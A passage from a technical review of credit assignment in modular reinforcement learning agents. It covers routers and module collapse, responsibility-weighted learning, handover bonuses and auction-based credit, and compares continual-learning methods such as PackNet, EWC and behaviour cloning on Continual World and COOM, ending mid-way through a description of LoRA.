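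An agent can also decide at each step how far to look ahead. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a stored action only if the agent values that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Their method succeeded in 74% of trials on six groups of OGBench tasks, compared with 49% for the best fixed length. Of its targets, 77% covered only one step, and none covered more than six. By the modularity criterion's reasoning, only the extended targets link the feedback for different steps, so an agent may be able to pass rewards back faster while keeping most of its feedback separate. Nobody has tested this with separate parameters for each decision.

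Another option is to let each decision cover several steps. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) notes that treating a sequence of actions as one decision reduces the number of updates needed to carry a reward back. In the two-room maze, for example, each module controlled a whole skill, so a single one-step update covered all the movements needed to open the door. But an agent following a fixed sequence can't react until the sequence ends. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a standard method with sequences of eight actions reached a success rate of 100% on a group of five tasks with two cubes, but 0% on two groups of maze tasks for a humanoid robot. When they combined action sequences with their own rule for extending targets, success in the mazes rose to 88% and 29%, so acting in sequences doesn't rule out success there. Skills that respond to each new observation avoid the delay, but they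 need training first.

### Auctions after 2021

No one appears to have independently replicated the nine transfer results. Later work has developed the idea of separate feedback, and especially the auction, without testing the modularity criterion. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) trained agents to keep several internal variables in balance. An agent with a separate value learner for each variable, each trained only on that variable's reward, needed less experience to learn than an agent with a single DQN. The environment gave each module its own reward, so the agent didn't have to divide one reward among modules that act together.

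*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses payments between language-model agents to assign credit. All the agents run on the same frozen model but have different instructions. The agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. Agents that run out of money disappear, and the system creates variations of the rich ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the system solved 57.0% in its best run and 43.9% on average over runs, compared with 51.9% for a single agent with no restrictions on its role or answer length. Bids stay fixed once an agent has entered the auction, so the credit determines which agents survive rather than how any module's parameters change.

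In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) examine what happens without copies. They argue that companies selling the services of AI agents would have no reason to supply exact copies, since competition between copies reduces profit to zero. A designer can freely copy modules inside one agent, so this objection doesn't apply there, but their other finding does. In a simulated chain of translators with only one bidder for each step, the bidder could win while paying almost nothing. Earlier translators then received no credit for useful work, and the whole chain failed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the payments, so exact copies weren't necessary.

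They also found that PPO can be a poor way to train bids. In a test where agents gathered information to answer questions about news and other topics, a market with PPO-trained bids succeeded 40.0% of the time, while a market with a different learning rule succeeded 73.4% of the time. When an agent raises its bid and still loses, it makes zero profit, which is less than its usual profit, so PPO lowers the bid even though the agent needs to raise it. The auctions in this test charged winners their own bids, unlike those in the cloned Vickrey society, but the society's losing modules also train on a utility of zero.

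## Dividing one reward among modules

Each module in Chang and colleagues' auctions scores a single action. In most of the other agents, a module holds a whole skill and a router selects it, so every reward follows both the router's choice of module and the module's choice of action. If the robot drops a box, the reward is the same whichever choice was wrong, but the part that should change is different. If the router selected the door module, only the router should change. If the router correctly selected the lifting module, which then closed the fingers too loosely, only the lifting module should change.

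A router that selects modules at random, according to its own probabilities, can learn with REINFORCE just as a policy does. If it picks module m with probability p(m|s), and the module picks action a with probability π_m(a|s), the updates are

φ ← φ + α G ∇ log p(m|s)

θ_m ← θ_m + α G ∇ log π_m(a|s)

where φ stands for the router's parameters. Both updates contain the same return G. If dropping the box gives a return of −1, the router becomes less likely to select this module in this state and the module becomes less likely to repeat the action, whichever of them was at fault. Over many trials these errors tend to average out, since wrong choices of module precede low returns more often than right ones. But the router compares the modules only at their current level of skill, and that level depends on how often the router has selected them.

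### How one module takes over

Suppose a router chooses between two untrained modules for lifting boxes, each of which succeeds half the time. With enough practice, module A would reach a success rate of 70% and module B 95%. Each success closes a fifth of the gap between a module's current rate and its limit. The router receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and learns with a step size of 1. By luck, it selects A three times in a row, and A succeeds each time.

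| Successes so far, all by A | Probability that the router selects A | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Selecting A more often is now correct, because A is the better module. B would overtake A with practice, but the router selects B in only 13% of trials, and less often after each further success by A. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, use the term module collapse for this outcome, in which the network keeps using a few modules and leaves the rest idle. If the router also comes to select A for the door, the agent is in effect a monolithic network with unused parameters.

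Earlier work often countered collapse by penalizing uneven use of the modules. Such a penalty keeps every module in use but gives the router no information about which module suits which input. This may be why it hardly changed the scores in Willi and colleagues' experiments.

### Credit by prediction

The reward need not train the router at all. Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave each module two parts, a model that predicts how the state will change and a controller that learns from reward. After every step, the agent compares the predictions with what happened and computes a responsibility signal for each module i:

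λ_i = exp(−e_i² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−e_j² / 2σ²)

Here e_i is the module's prediction error and σ sets how sharply the signal favours the best prediction. The signals add up to one. They weight the modules' predictions and actions, and they also scale the learning of both parts. If δ is the temporal-difference error of the whole agent, module i learns from

δ_i = λ_i δ

If two modules have prediction errors of 1 and 2, and σ is 1, their responsibilities are 0.82 and 0.18. A temporal-difference error of −0.5 then becomes −0.41 for the first module and −0.09 for the second. Lowering σ to 0.5 raises the first module's responsibility to 0.998. In the control experiments, the method moved σ towards twice the average prediction error after each trial. All the modules could therefore learn at first, and the gating became more selective as their predictions improved.

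Prediction errors are available at every step, even without a reward, which makes them useful when rewards are rare. Doya and colleagues tested this in a hunting game on a 7 × 7 grid whose edges wrap around. The prey moves diagonally in one of four directions, chosen at random for each trial, and the agent observes only the prey's relative position. A catch earns a reward of 10, and each step incurs a penalty of 1. Over ten runs, an agent with four modules came close to catching the prey in the fewest possible steps, and each module specialised in one direction of movement.

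A rival method, compositional Q-learning, assigned modules by how well they predicted value rather than movement. In most runs its modules failed to specialise, and it did no better than ordinary Q-learning. Doya and colleagues suggest this happened because the four kinds of prey have almost the same value while they are far away, but move differently from the first step. This is evidence that predicting movement can be a better basis for choosing modules than predicting value. However, the successful agent also used its movement models to plan each action, and the other two agents had no such models, so the difference in performance may not be due to module choice alone.

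In a second task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. One module came to control the pendulum near the bottom and another near the top. Agents with two, four or eight modules all learned much faster than a monolithic actor-critic, although extra modules made learning more variable. The modular agents also had the advantage that the method calculated each controller from a simple local model instead of learning it by trial and error. Doya and colleagues chose linear models partly to avoid collapse, because a module with a flexible nonlinear model might come to handle most of the task, whereas a linear one can fit only part of it.

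The pendulum experiment also showed how modules move between tasks. After 50 trials with one pendulum, the researchers began to alternate it with another that was ten times as long. At first the modules adapted to both, and performance on the original pendulum got worse. Later, different modules specialized in each pendulum, and the agent could swing up both. Four of the ten runs had begun with an uneven division, in which three modules shared one region, but these runs ended the same way. Since both pendulums kept returning, the test shows recovery from interference rather than retention during a long absence.

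Responsibility indicates which module's model fits the situation, not whether the module acted well. A lifting module may predict every movement of the box correctly and still hold it too loosely. Like the autoencoders described earlier, responsibility signals can't separate tasks that differ only in their rewards. Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues (2012) extended the approach to cases where both the movements and the rewards change, such as when a robot can't observe the goals of its partner and opponents.

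### When one module hands over to another

Suppose one module grips a box, a second carries it, and only the second receives a reward. The first module still needs credit for a good grip. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, that credit comes from the value of the next state. But if each module has its own value estimates, the gripping module may have a low estimate for states in which the carrying module takes over, because it has never received a reward there. A controller that plans with those estimates will avoid the handover.

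Scaling one overall error by responsibility doesn't reliably correct this, because the agent's estimate is a weighted sum, V = Σ_i λ_i V_i, and many combinations of module values give the same sum. With two responsibilities of 0.5, module values of 0.6 and 0.6 give V = 0.6, and so do 1.2 and 0. If 0.6 is correct, the overall error is zero in both cases and learning stops, even though a controller that relies on the second module's zero has no target.

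Samejima, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning*, therefore gave each module its own error:

δ_i = r_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s)

The "modular reward" r_i is the actual reward r plus a bonus for passing control to a module with a higher value. If λ_j and λ_j′ are module j's responsibilities before and after the step, the total bonus is

B = γ Σ_j (λ_j′ − λ_j) V_j(s′)

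The method gives this bonus only to modules whose responsibility is falling. If λ_i⁻ equals λ_i for those modules and 0 for all others, then

r_i = r + B λ_i⁻ / Σ_k (λ_k⁻)²

The division ensures that the module errors, weighted by responsibility, add up to the agent's overall error.

Suppose control passes completely from the gripping module to the carrying module, with γ = 0.9 and no reward at that step. In the new state, the gripping module's estimate is 0.1 and the carrying module's is 0.8. The gripping module receives the whole bonus, 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.63. Its target becomes 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.72, which is the carrying module's estimate after discounting, so the grip now earns credit for leading to a state that another module can use.

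Samejima and colleagues tested the method on a harder hunting game. Four kinds of target appeared in a fixed order, the agent couldn't see which kind it faced, and only the fourth catch earned a reward. The agent with modular rewards reached nearly optimal performance sooner than one that scaled the overall error by responsibility.

The pendulum gave a clearer comparison. This time the agent received a reward only near the upright position. With the scaled error, it rarely swung the pendulum up within 200 trials, because the reward earned by the upper module did little to train the lower one. Giving the bonus equally to both modules helped, and giving it to the module that was handing over helped more. The researchers had calculated the prediction models in advance, so the three versions used the same modules, assigned them in the same way, and differed in how they divided the reward. Few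 experiments test so directly how to divide credit among modules. However, each version had only five runs and used two modules that took over from each other predictably. Samejima and colleagues left learning longer sequences of modules to future work.

### Modules that act at the same time

Handover bonuses don't help when several modules act together. A robot may carry a box while another module keeps it away from people, and at the end it receives a single number. If the total is the sum of the modules' separate contributions, the agent can keep an estimate r̂_i of each contribution. After a total of G, it corrects the estimate of every module in use:

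r̂_i ← r̂_i + β (G − Σ_j r̂_j)

The sum covers the modules in use, and β is a step size. Suppose the true contributions are 1 from carrying and 3 from avoiding people, both estimates start at 0, and β is 0.5. After the first total of 4, both estimates rise to 2. They add up to 4, so the error is zero, and they will stay at 2 as long as the two modules always work together.

If the robot then carries a box through an empty room, the total is 1 and the carrying estimate falls to 1.5. The next time both modules work, the estimates add up to only 3.5, so both rise by 0.25, to 1.75 and 2.25. As the two situations alternate, the estimates approach 1 and 3. The agent can divide a summed reward only if it uses the modules in different combinations. Mendez and Eaton's robot needs all its modules at every step, so the combination never varies within a single task.

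Designers can avoid the estimation by supplying the parts of the reward separately. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one value function, or head, for each part of the reward. Each part usually depends on only some features of the environment, so its value is easier to learn than that of the whole. The agent adds up the heads' values to choose its actions. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives the target for head n as

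y_n = r_n + γ max_a′ Q_n(s′, a′)

Each head therefore assumes that the agent will next do what is best for that head alone. Suppose a robot can go left to a fruit worth 1 or right to one worth 0.8, the episode ends after either move, and each fruit has its own head. With γ = 0.9, the heads' targets one step earlier are 0.90 and 0.72, which add up to 1.62. The correct total is 0.90, because the robot can fetch only one fruit.

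A later method, RD², removes this error by using the same next action for every head, the one with the highest summed value. In the example, that action is going left, so the targets are 0.90 and 0. However, the heads are no longer independent. If the estimate for the fruit on the right rises above 1, the shared next action changes, and so does the target for the fruit on the left.

van Seijen and colleagues' agent achieved above-human scores in the game Ms. Pac-Man. This supports the use of separate reward signals where a designer can provide them. As with Dulberg and colleagues' agents, it doesn't show that an agent could have found the division by itself.

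### Changing the router and the modules in turn

If the router and the modules learn from the same result at the same moment, each has to adapt to a moving target. Kirsch and colleagues separated the two kinds of change in a supervised setting. Their algorithm stores an assignment for every training example, which lists the modules that process it, and starts with random assignments. It then repeats two stages:

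1. **Reassignment.** For a small batch of examples, the router proposes several new assignments. The algorithm scores each one, and the stored one, by multiplying the probability that the selected modules give to the correct answer by the router's own probability for the assignment. It keeps the best. The modules don't change.
2. **Training.** With the assignments fixed, the algorithm takes many gradient steps. The modules learn to answer the examples assigned to them, and the router learns to predict the stored assignments.

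Suppose module A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and module B gives it 0.2, while the router gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7. Multiplying each module's two probabilities gives 0.27 for A and 0.14 for B, so the example goes to A even though the router gave B the higher probability. Since the first assignments are random, all the modules get some training before the router's probabilities become strongly skewed. Kirsch and colleagues had to train for many steps between reassignments to avoid collapse, but they needed no penalty for uneven use.

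They compared this with a router trained by REINFORCE, whose reward was the log-probability of the correct answer, and with noisy top-k gating, which adds random noise to the router's scores. The task was to predict the next word in a text collection of 0.9 million words. The table gives the perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty (lower is better).

| Method | One of 5 modules | One of 15 modules | Three of 5 modules | Three of 15 modules |
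|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating algorithm | 236.8 | 229.7 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
| REINFORCE | 240.5 | 240.8 | 267.6 | 274.1 |
| Noisy top-k | 338.3 | 422.6 | – | – |

A network that always used the same module scored 247.4, and one that always used the same three scored 241.3. A single well-chosen module therefore did better than three fixed ones, using a third of the module computation. The REINFORCE router also beat the single fixed module when it selected only one, so training a router by reward can work. It did much worse when it selected three, with one score to guide all three choices. In image classification, the alternating algorithm fitted the training images better than a network without modules but didn't generalise better, because the router overfitted.

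This algorithm, like Vyas's auction, needs the correct answer to compare modules, so a robot couldn't easily use it. It also runs several assignments on the same example, whereas a robot at a door can try only one module before the door has moved. To find out what another module would have achieved, the robot would need a good model of the environment or would have to return many times to nearly the same state.

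### A correct assignment is valuable but hard to find

How much does an agent lose if its router assigns modules imperfectly? Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured this with synthetic supervised data for which they knew the right assignment. Each example came from one of several rules. In the simplest version, a rule multiplied two inputs by its own pair of numbers and added the results. The network received the inputs and a label identifying the rule, and it had exactly one module per rule. The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of four types:

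- a monolithic network
- a modular network whose router received both the inputs and the label
- a modular network whose router received only the label
- a modular network with a fixed, correct assignment of rules to modules

Networks given the correct assignment did best in most comparisons and also learned faster. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules, and monolithic networks often did as well when there were only a few. Modular networks that learned their own assignment usually beat the monolithic ones, but often by a small margin. Letting the router see only the label helped somewhat, but training still rarely found the one-to-one assignment that the label made possible.

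Mittal and colleagues measured collapse and specialisation separately. One of their collapse measures is 1 − R × (the share of examples sent to the least used module), where R is the number of modules. Specialisation depends on how well an example's rule can be predicted from the module that processed it. Suppose there are two equally common rules, and a router sends half the examples of each rule to each of two modules. Each module has a share of 0.5, so the collapse measure is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, the best possible value. But the modules haven't specialised, because both process the same mix of rules. A penalty for uneven use can therefore prevent collapse without producing a useful division of labour. In the experiments, learned routers showed both collapse and poor specialisation, and these problems grew with the number of rules.

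The researchers didn't tune the training settings, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the networks were also trained under unusually favourable conditions, with unlimited data, a correct answer for every example, the right number of modules and a label for the rule. An agent that learns from reward usually has none of these, and its router has less information for finding a good assignment.

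### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, designed a network whose modules compete for the input at every step. Each module is a small recurrent network with its own memory. A step has three parts:

1. Every module compares a query, computed from its memory, with the current input and with an empty input of zeros. The k modules that pay least attention to the empty input become active.
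2. Each active module reads the input and updates its memory. The others keep their memories unchanged.
3. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules, including the inactive ones.

A gradient can still reach a module while its memory stays unchanged. If a module stored the colour of a key at step 10 and the agent needs it at step 60, the gradient passes back through the 50 idle steps and changes the parameters that stored the colour. The gradient doesn't shrink over those steps because the memory doesn't change during them. In a recurrent network that multiplied the gradient by 0.9 at every step, only half a percent would be left. The design therefore makes it easier to trace an output back to an old observation, but it confines updates less strictly than the hard gates described earlier.

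One supervised test required this kind of memory. The networks read a short sequence of characters, waited, and reproduced it. After training with waits of 50 steps, the modular network made no measurable errors with waits of 200, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, failed. Goyal and colleagues also trained agents with PPO to fetch an object in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. The agent with modules solved the task when all the distracting objects were familiar, and did much better than an LSTM agent when new ones appeared. On the full set of Atari games, with three runs per game, replacing the LSTM with the modules raised scores considerably overall.

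Removing the competition for the input made the Atari results much worse, but the network still did better than the LSTM, so the gain comes partly from selecting modules and partly from other features of the design. The competition also filters out irrelevant parts of the image, which would help an agent even if it didn't improve credit assignment.

### Fast modules and slow attention

*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes training the same kind of network in two loops. The fast loop updates the active modules and the output layer for the policy while the attention mechanisms stay fixed. The slow loop updates the attention mechanisms and the output layer for the value estimates while the modules stay fixed, and it learns from stretches of experience four times as long. Both loops use the PPO loss. As in Kirsch and colleagues'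 algorithm, the modules can adapt to a stable assignment before it changes.

This agent, with three of its five modules active at a time, learned nine tasks from BabyAI and a related set called MiniGrid faster than either an LSTM agent or the same modular network trained all at once. The differences were larger on the harder tasks. In another test, the agents learned to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in small rooms, and the researchers then tested them in larger rooms without further training.

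| Agent | Success in larger rooms | Success in the largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Modular network, two loops | 100% | 47% |
| LSTM, trained all at once | 100% | 19% |
| Modular network, trained all at once | 89% | 2% |

The modular network without the two loops did worst, so the modules alone didn't help here. An LSTM trained in two loops also did better than an ordinary LSTM, which shows that part of the benefit doesn't depend on modules. None of the three agents got much worse when transferred in the reverse direction, so there was no difference in retention on this test.

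Three further experiments help explain the result. Swapping the roles, so that attention changed fast and the modules slowly, worked less well. Training everything at once with a lower learning rate for the attention mechanisms also worked less well, which suggests that alternating the updates matters as well as their speed. Activating and updating only some of the modules in the fast loop worked much better than using all of them.

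The last finding comes closest to supporting the claim that confined updates improve credit assignment. But the comparison changed both which modules acted and which ones learned, so the result could come from better credit assignment, less interference, or more selective attention to the input. A cleaner test would use the same modules for every action and vary only which of them the reward changes. Ward and colleagues did this with their masks, though a monitor assigned the credit.

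Madan and colleagues found signs that the modules specialised. In a memory task, one module was always active when the agent was about to reach the goal, and another when it approached a junction. Switching off one of the three active modules raised the time needed from 192 to 243 frames, and switching off two raised it to 2,179. This shows that the agent depended on its active modules, but it would also depend on them if they had received the wrong credit during training. The researchers note that all the modules still learned from a single objective, and they suggest giving each module its own in future work.

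### Modules that train separately

A designer who knows what each module should do can give each one its own objective. Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that uses a map to find its way out of a maze. The map shows the exit but not the agent's position. The researchers split the work among four modules and blocked all gradients between them.

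| Module | Output | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Local map | A sketch of the visible surroundings | The true map around the agent |
| Localisation | A probability for each position on the map | The agent's true position |
| Map interpretation | The direction of the shortest path to the exit | The rewards at different places |
| Action | The next movement | The rewards and two internal bonuses |

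Each module has a short learning path, since its error passes through only its own layers. The designers can also test each module by itself. But no module can learn to adjust its output to suit the next one. If the action module would work better with information about a nearby dead end, no gradient will train the map interpretation module to output it. The designers have to anticipate what information later modules will need when they define the outputs.

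The action module's first bonus rewards it for reducing uncertainty about the position, measured as the fall in entropy. The entropy of N equally likely positions is log N, so a turn that narrows four such positions to two earns log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. The second bonus rewards movement in the suggested direction. These bonuses give the action module frequent feedback, but they depend on the accuracy of the other modules. If the localisation module's estimate narrows to the wrong position, the action module still receives the first bonus.

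The agent trained on mazes of up to 13 × 13 cells. It found the exit within 4,500 steps in at least 99% of new mazes up to that size and in 91% of new 21 × 21 mazes. To find out where it lost time, Brunner and colleagues trained an action module that received the true position and the best direction. This module needed far fewer steps, and most of the difference came from turns that the full agent made to work out where it was. Replacing a module's output with the correct answer reliably shows which module is at fault, but only a designer who has the correct answer can do this.

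Blocking gradients between the modules may have made learning easier, but the researchers didn't test this by training the same network without the block. The agent also needed its true position during training. The researchers therefore did most of the structural credit assignment before training, when they decided which signal would train which module.

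## How well agents without modules retain skills

A network without modules can also protect old skills, so a test of whether modules improve retention should compare modular agents with non-modular agents that have some protection against forgetting. The three main kinds of protection are penalising changes to important weights, replaying old experience, and training the agent to copy its old policy's behaviour. Large pretrained models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes keep their skills without any of these.

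### Penalties, replay and copied behaviour

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes a weight harder to change the more the old tasks depend on it. It estimates the importance F_i of weight i as the average square of the weight's gradient on old data. The update is

θ_i ← θ_i − η [∂L_new/∂θ_i + λ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)]

where θ_i* is the weight's value at the end of the old task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the single weight from the earlier worked example, which should be 1 for the old task and −1 for the new one. If λF is 9, training stops at 0.8, where the two terms cancel. The agent keeps most of the old skill but barely starts on the new one. In a larger network, weights that matter little to the old task can change instead. EWC stores the old weights and their importances, but no experience.

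Replay adds the loss on stored experience to the loss on the new task:

θ ← θ − η [∇L_new + β ∇L_stored]

where β is the weight given to the old tasks. In an actor-critic agent, the critic then has to fit the old and new tasks together, using targets that it computes from its own changing estimates. A-GEM, a cheaper variant, uses the stored data only as a check. If the new gradient and the stored one have a negative inner product, so that a step for the new task would raise the old loss, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient.

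Behaviour copying, or behavioural cloning, saves some states from the old task together with the old policy's action probabilities. The update is

θ ← θ − η [∇L_new + β ∇KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the old policy pushes, pulls or lifts with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and training on the box has changed these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.20, and reducing it by gradient descent raises the score for pushing and lowers the other two. This term doesn't use rewards or value estimates, so errors in the critic can't distort it.

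### Continual World

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) compared these kinds of protection with PackNet, which freezes a share of the weights for each task. A simulated robot arm learned ten Meta-World tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a window, and then the same ten again, with a million steps per task each time. The agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a buffer of recent experience. Each result in the table averages 20 runs. The fourth column, the sum of the first two, is the average score immediately after training on each task.

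| Method | Final performance | Forgetting | Score right after training | Forward transfer | Stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 | None |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 | None |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 | None |
| Replay of all experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 | Everything |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 | A sample |
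| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 | None |

EWC forgot almost as little as PackNet, but its final performance was lower because its penalty made it worse at learning new tasks. So in this test, the advantage of reserving weights for each task, as PackNet does, was in learning rather than retention. Replay also had a low forgetting score, but only because the agent had learned little that it could forget.

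The column also shows that an agent saving its fine-tuned network after each task would have ended with 0.78, close to PackNet's 0.80. It would have needed 20 networks, whereas PackNet needed about 50% more parameters than the ordinary agent.

Each task had its own output layer, so all the agents received task labels and none was strictly monolithic. PackNet also used the label to select its weights.

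None of the methods gained much from training on the same tasks again. PackNet's forward transfer fell from 0.21 in the first half to 0.17 in the second, and fine-tuning's fell from 0.32 to 0.08. Like Malagón and colleagues, Wołczyk and colleagues attribute this partly to the empty buffer and random actions at the start of each task.

Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, even when the tasks have the same names. PackNet reached only 0.24 on Malagón and colleagues' sequence of ten Meta-World tasks played twice. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues note that Continual World originally used the first version of the Meta-World tasks, whose reward function had faults that the second version corrected.

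### Copying the policy but not the critic

A year later, the same group did better than PackNet without freezing weights. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) saved a small set of states from each task and trained the agent to copy the old policy's behaviour on them. On the 20-task sequence, this agent reached a final performance of 0.83 (90% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.85), against 0.80 (0.79 to 0.82) for PackNet. On the ten-task sequence both scored 0.84, but the copying agent had higher forward transfer (0.41 against 0.26).

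The researchers then improved exploration by having their agent, ClonEx-SAC, try all its old policies at the start of a task and use the one with the highest return to collect its first experience. Final performance rose to 0.87 and forward transfer to 0.54. The same change raised PackNet's performance only from 0.80 to 0.82, so better exploration alone doesn't explain why copying performed better.

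The experiments also suggest that plain replay failed because replaying all experience trains the critic on every old task. The agents need a critic only while they are learning a task, so forgetting in the critic doesn't directly harm old skills, but penalties that prevent it do harm learning. When the copying agent also had to preserve its old value estimates, its performance on ten tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.77 even at a low penalty strength, and fell further at higher ones.

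Modular designs that freeze old parts of a critic may hinder learning, because features that help as a starting point can be a serious obstacle if the agent can't change them. In tests on 100 pairs of tasks, starting the second task with the first task's critic gave a forward transfer of 0.20, and starting with the first task's policy gave 0.06. But freezing the critic's hidden layers and training only its output layer lowered forward transfer to −1.29, and it was negative for every pair.

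### COOM

In *COOM*, Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with camera images, in 3D scenes built on the shooting game Doom. One sequence keeps the same goal, shooting enemies, but changes the textures, enemies and obstacles. The other also changes the goal, so an agent that has learned to seek out enemies later has to hide from them. Agents trained for 200,000 steps per task and received task labels. The table shows results for the eight-task sequences, averaged over ten runs.

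| Method | Same goal: performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Different goals: performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.92 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.71 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| EWC | 0.76 | −0.04 | −0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
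| A-GEM | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

PackNet and behaviour copying again did best, and neither forgot. Copying did better than PackNet when the goals differed, even though one would expect separate weights to help most there. On a harder version of the same eight goals, PackNet scored 0.20 and copying 0.13, while no other method scored above 0.10. Hardly any agent learned these harder tasks, so the scores reflect learning more than retention.

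Replay of all experience worked well here, although it had failed on Continual World's robot arm tasks. It scored 0.89 on both four-task sequences, while PackNet scored 0.92 and 0.87. Mendez and colleagues' replay with BCQ also protected old skills, so the failure on Continual World doesn't rule out replay in general.

The performance column is hard to interpret. The paper's formula averages the scores on all eight tasks over the entire run, including the time before the agent has trained on the later ones. An agent that scored 0 on each task until training on it began, and 1 from then on, would average only 0.56. The table's values are much higher, which suggests either that they were measured at the end of training or that agents were already good at tasks they had not yet practised.

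### Tests without labels and newer benchmarks

Both benchmarks supply task labels, and Continual World needs them because its 12-number observations don't reveal the task. A monolithic network can sometimes do without labels. *Task Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning in Praise of a Simple Baseline* tested 3RL, the recurrent agent described earlier, on Meta-World. In some cases 3RL matched or beat agents that received labels, and even agents that trained on all the tasks at once. The paper attributes this to how quickly 3RL infers how a new task relates to earlier ones.

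More recent benchmarks extend the range of tasks. *MEAL* (2025) tests several agents that learn together, in environments that a program generates at adjustable difficulty. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) uses more realistic physics, with a wheeled robot that follows lines and pushes objects and a seven-jointed arm that reaches for targets. Pan and colleagues conclude that no single benchmark is ideal, since each emphasises different aspects of continual learning.

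### Why training by reward can forget less

The agents in these benchmarks start with random weights. Large language models and many robot models start with broad skills from pretraining, and how they learn a new task strongly affects what they forget. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, which learns from the model's own current attempts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

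They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply for mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the *new* task. Measuring this divergence required no old data, whereas behaviour copying needs stored data to limit a similar divergence on old states. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, a curve based on the new-task divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

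On-policy learning keeps the divergence small because it can only reinforce actions that the model already takes. Suppose a robot pushes a door with its left hand 60% of the time, pushes with its right hand 10% of the time and pulls otherwise, and only pushing opens the door. Among the policies that always succeed, the closest to the original keeps the ratio of the two pushes, with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. Its divergence from the original is log(1/0.7) = 0.36. If the robot instead learns from a supervised data set that shows only right-handed pushes, it must move to a policy that also always succeeds but has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy gradients with a reward of 0 or 1 converge to the closest successful policy.

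Two further experiments show that the reward isn't essential to retaining skills. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the correct answers closest to the model's original behaviour, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tested a proposal by Lai and colleagues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns from failures as well as successes. A version that learned only from the model's own successes preserved skills about as well as the full method, while an offline method that used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

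Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills. They did not test methods such as SAC, which learn from older experience in a buffer, so their results don't conflict with the severe forgetting seen in fine-tuned agents on Continual World. But Willi and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an on-policy method, and a small monolithic network still lost much of its skill. On-policy learning may therefore cause less forgetting than imitation but still cause a lot.

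### Robot models that learn tasks in sequence

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, on a longer sequence of tasks. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and three sets of five tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a carton of milk in a basket.

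The researchers trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights W₀ fixed and learns an adapter, the product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

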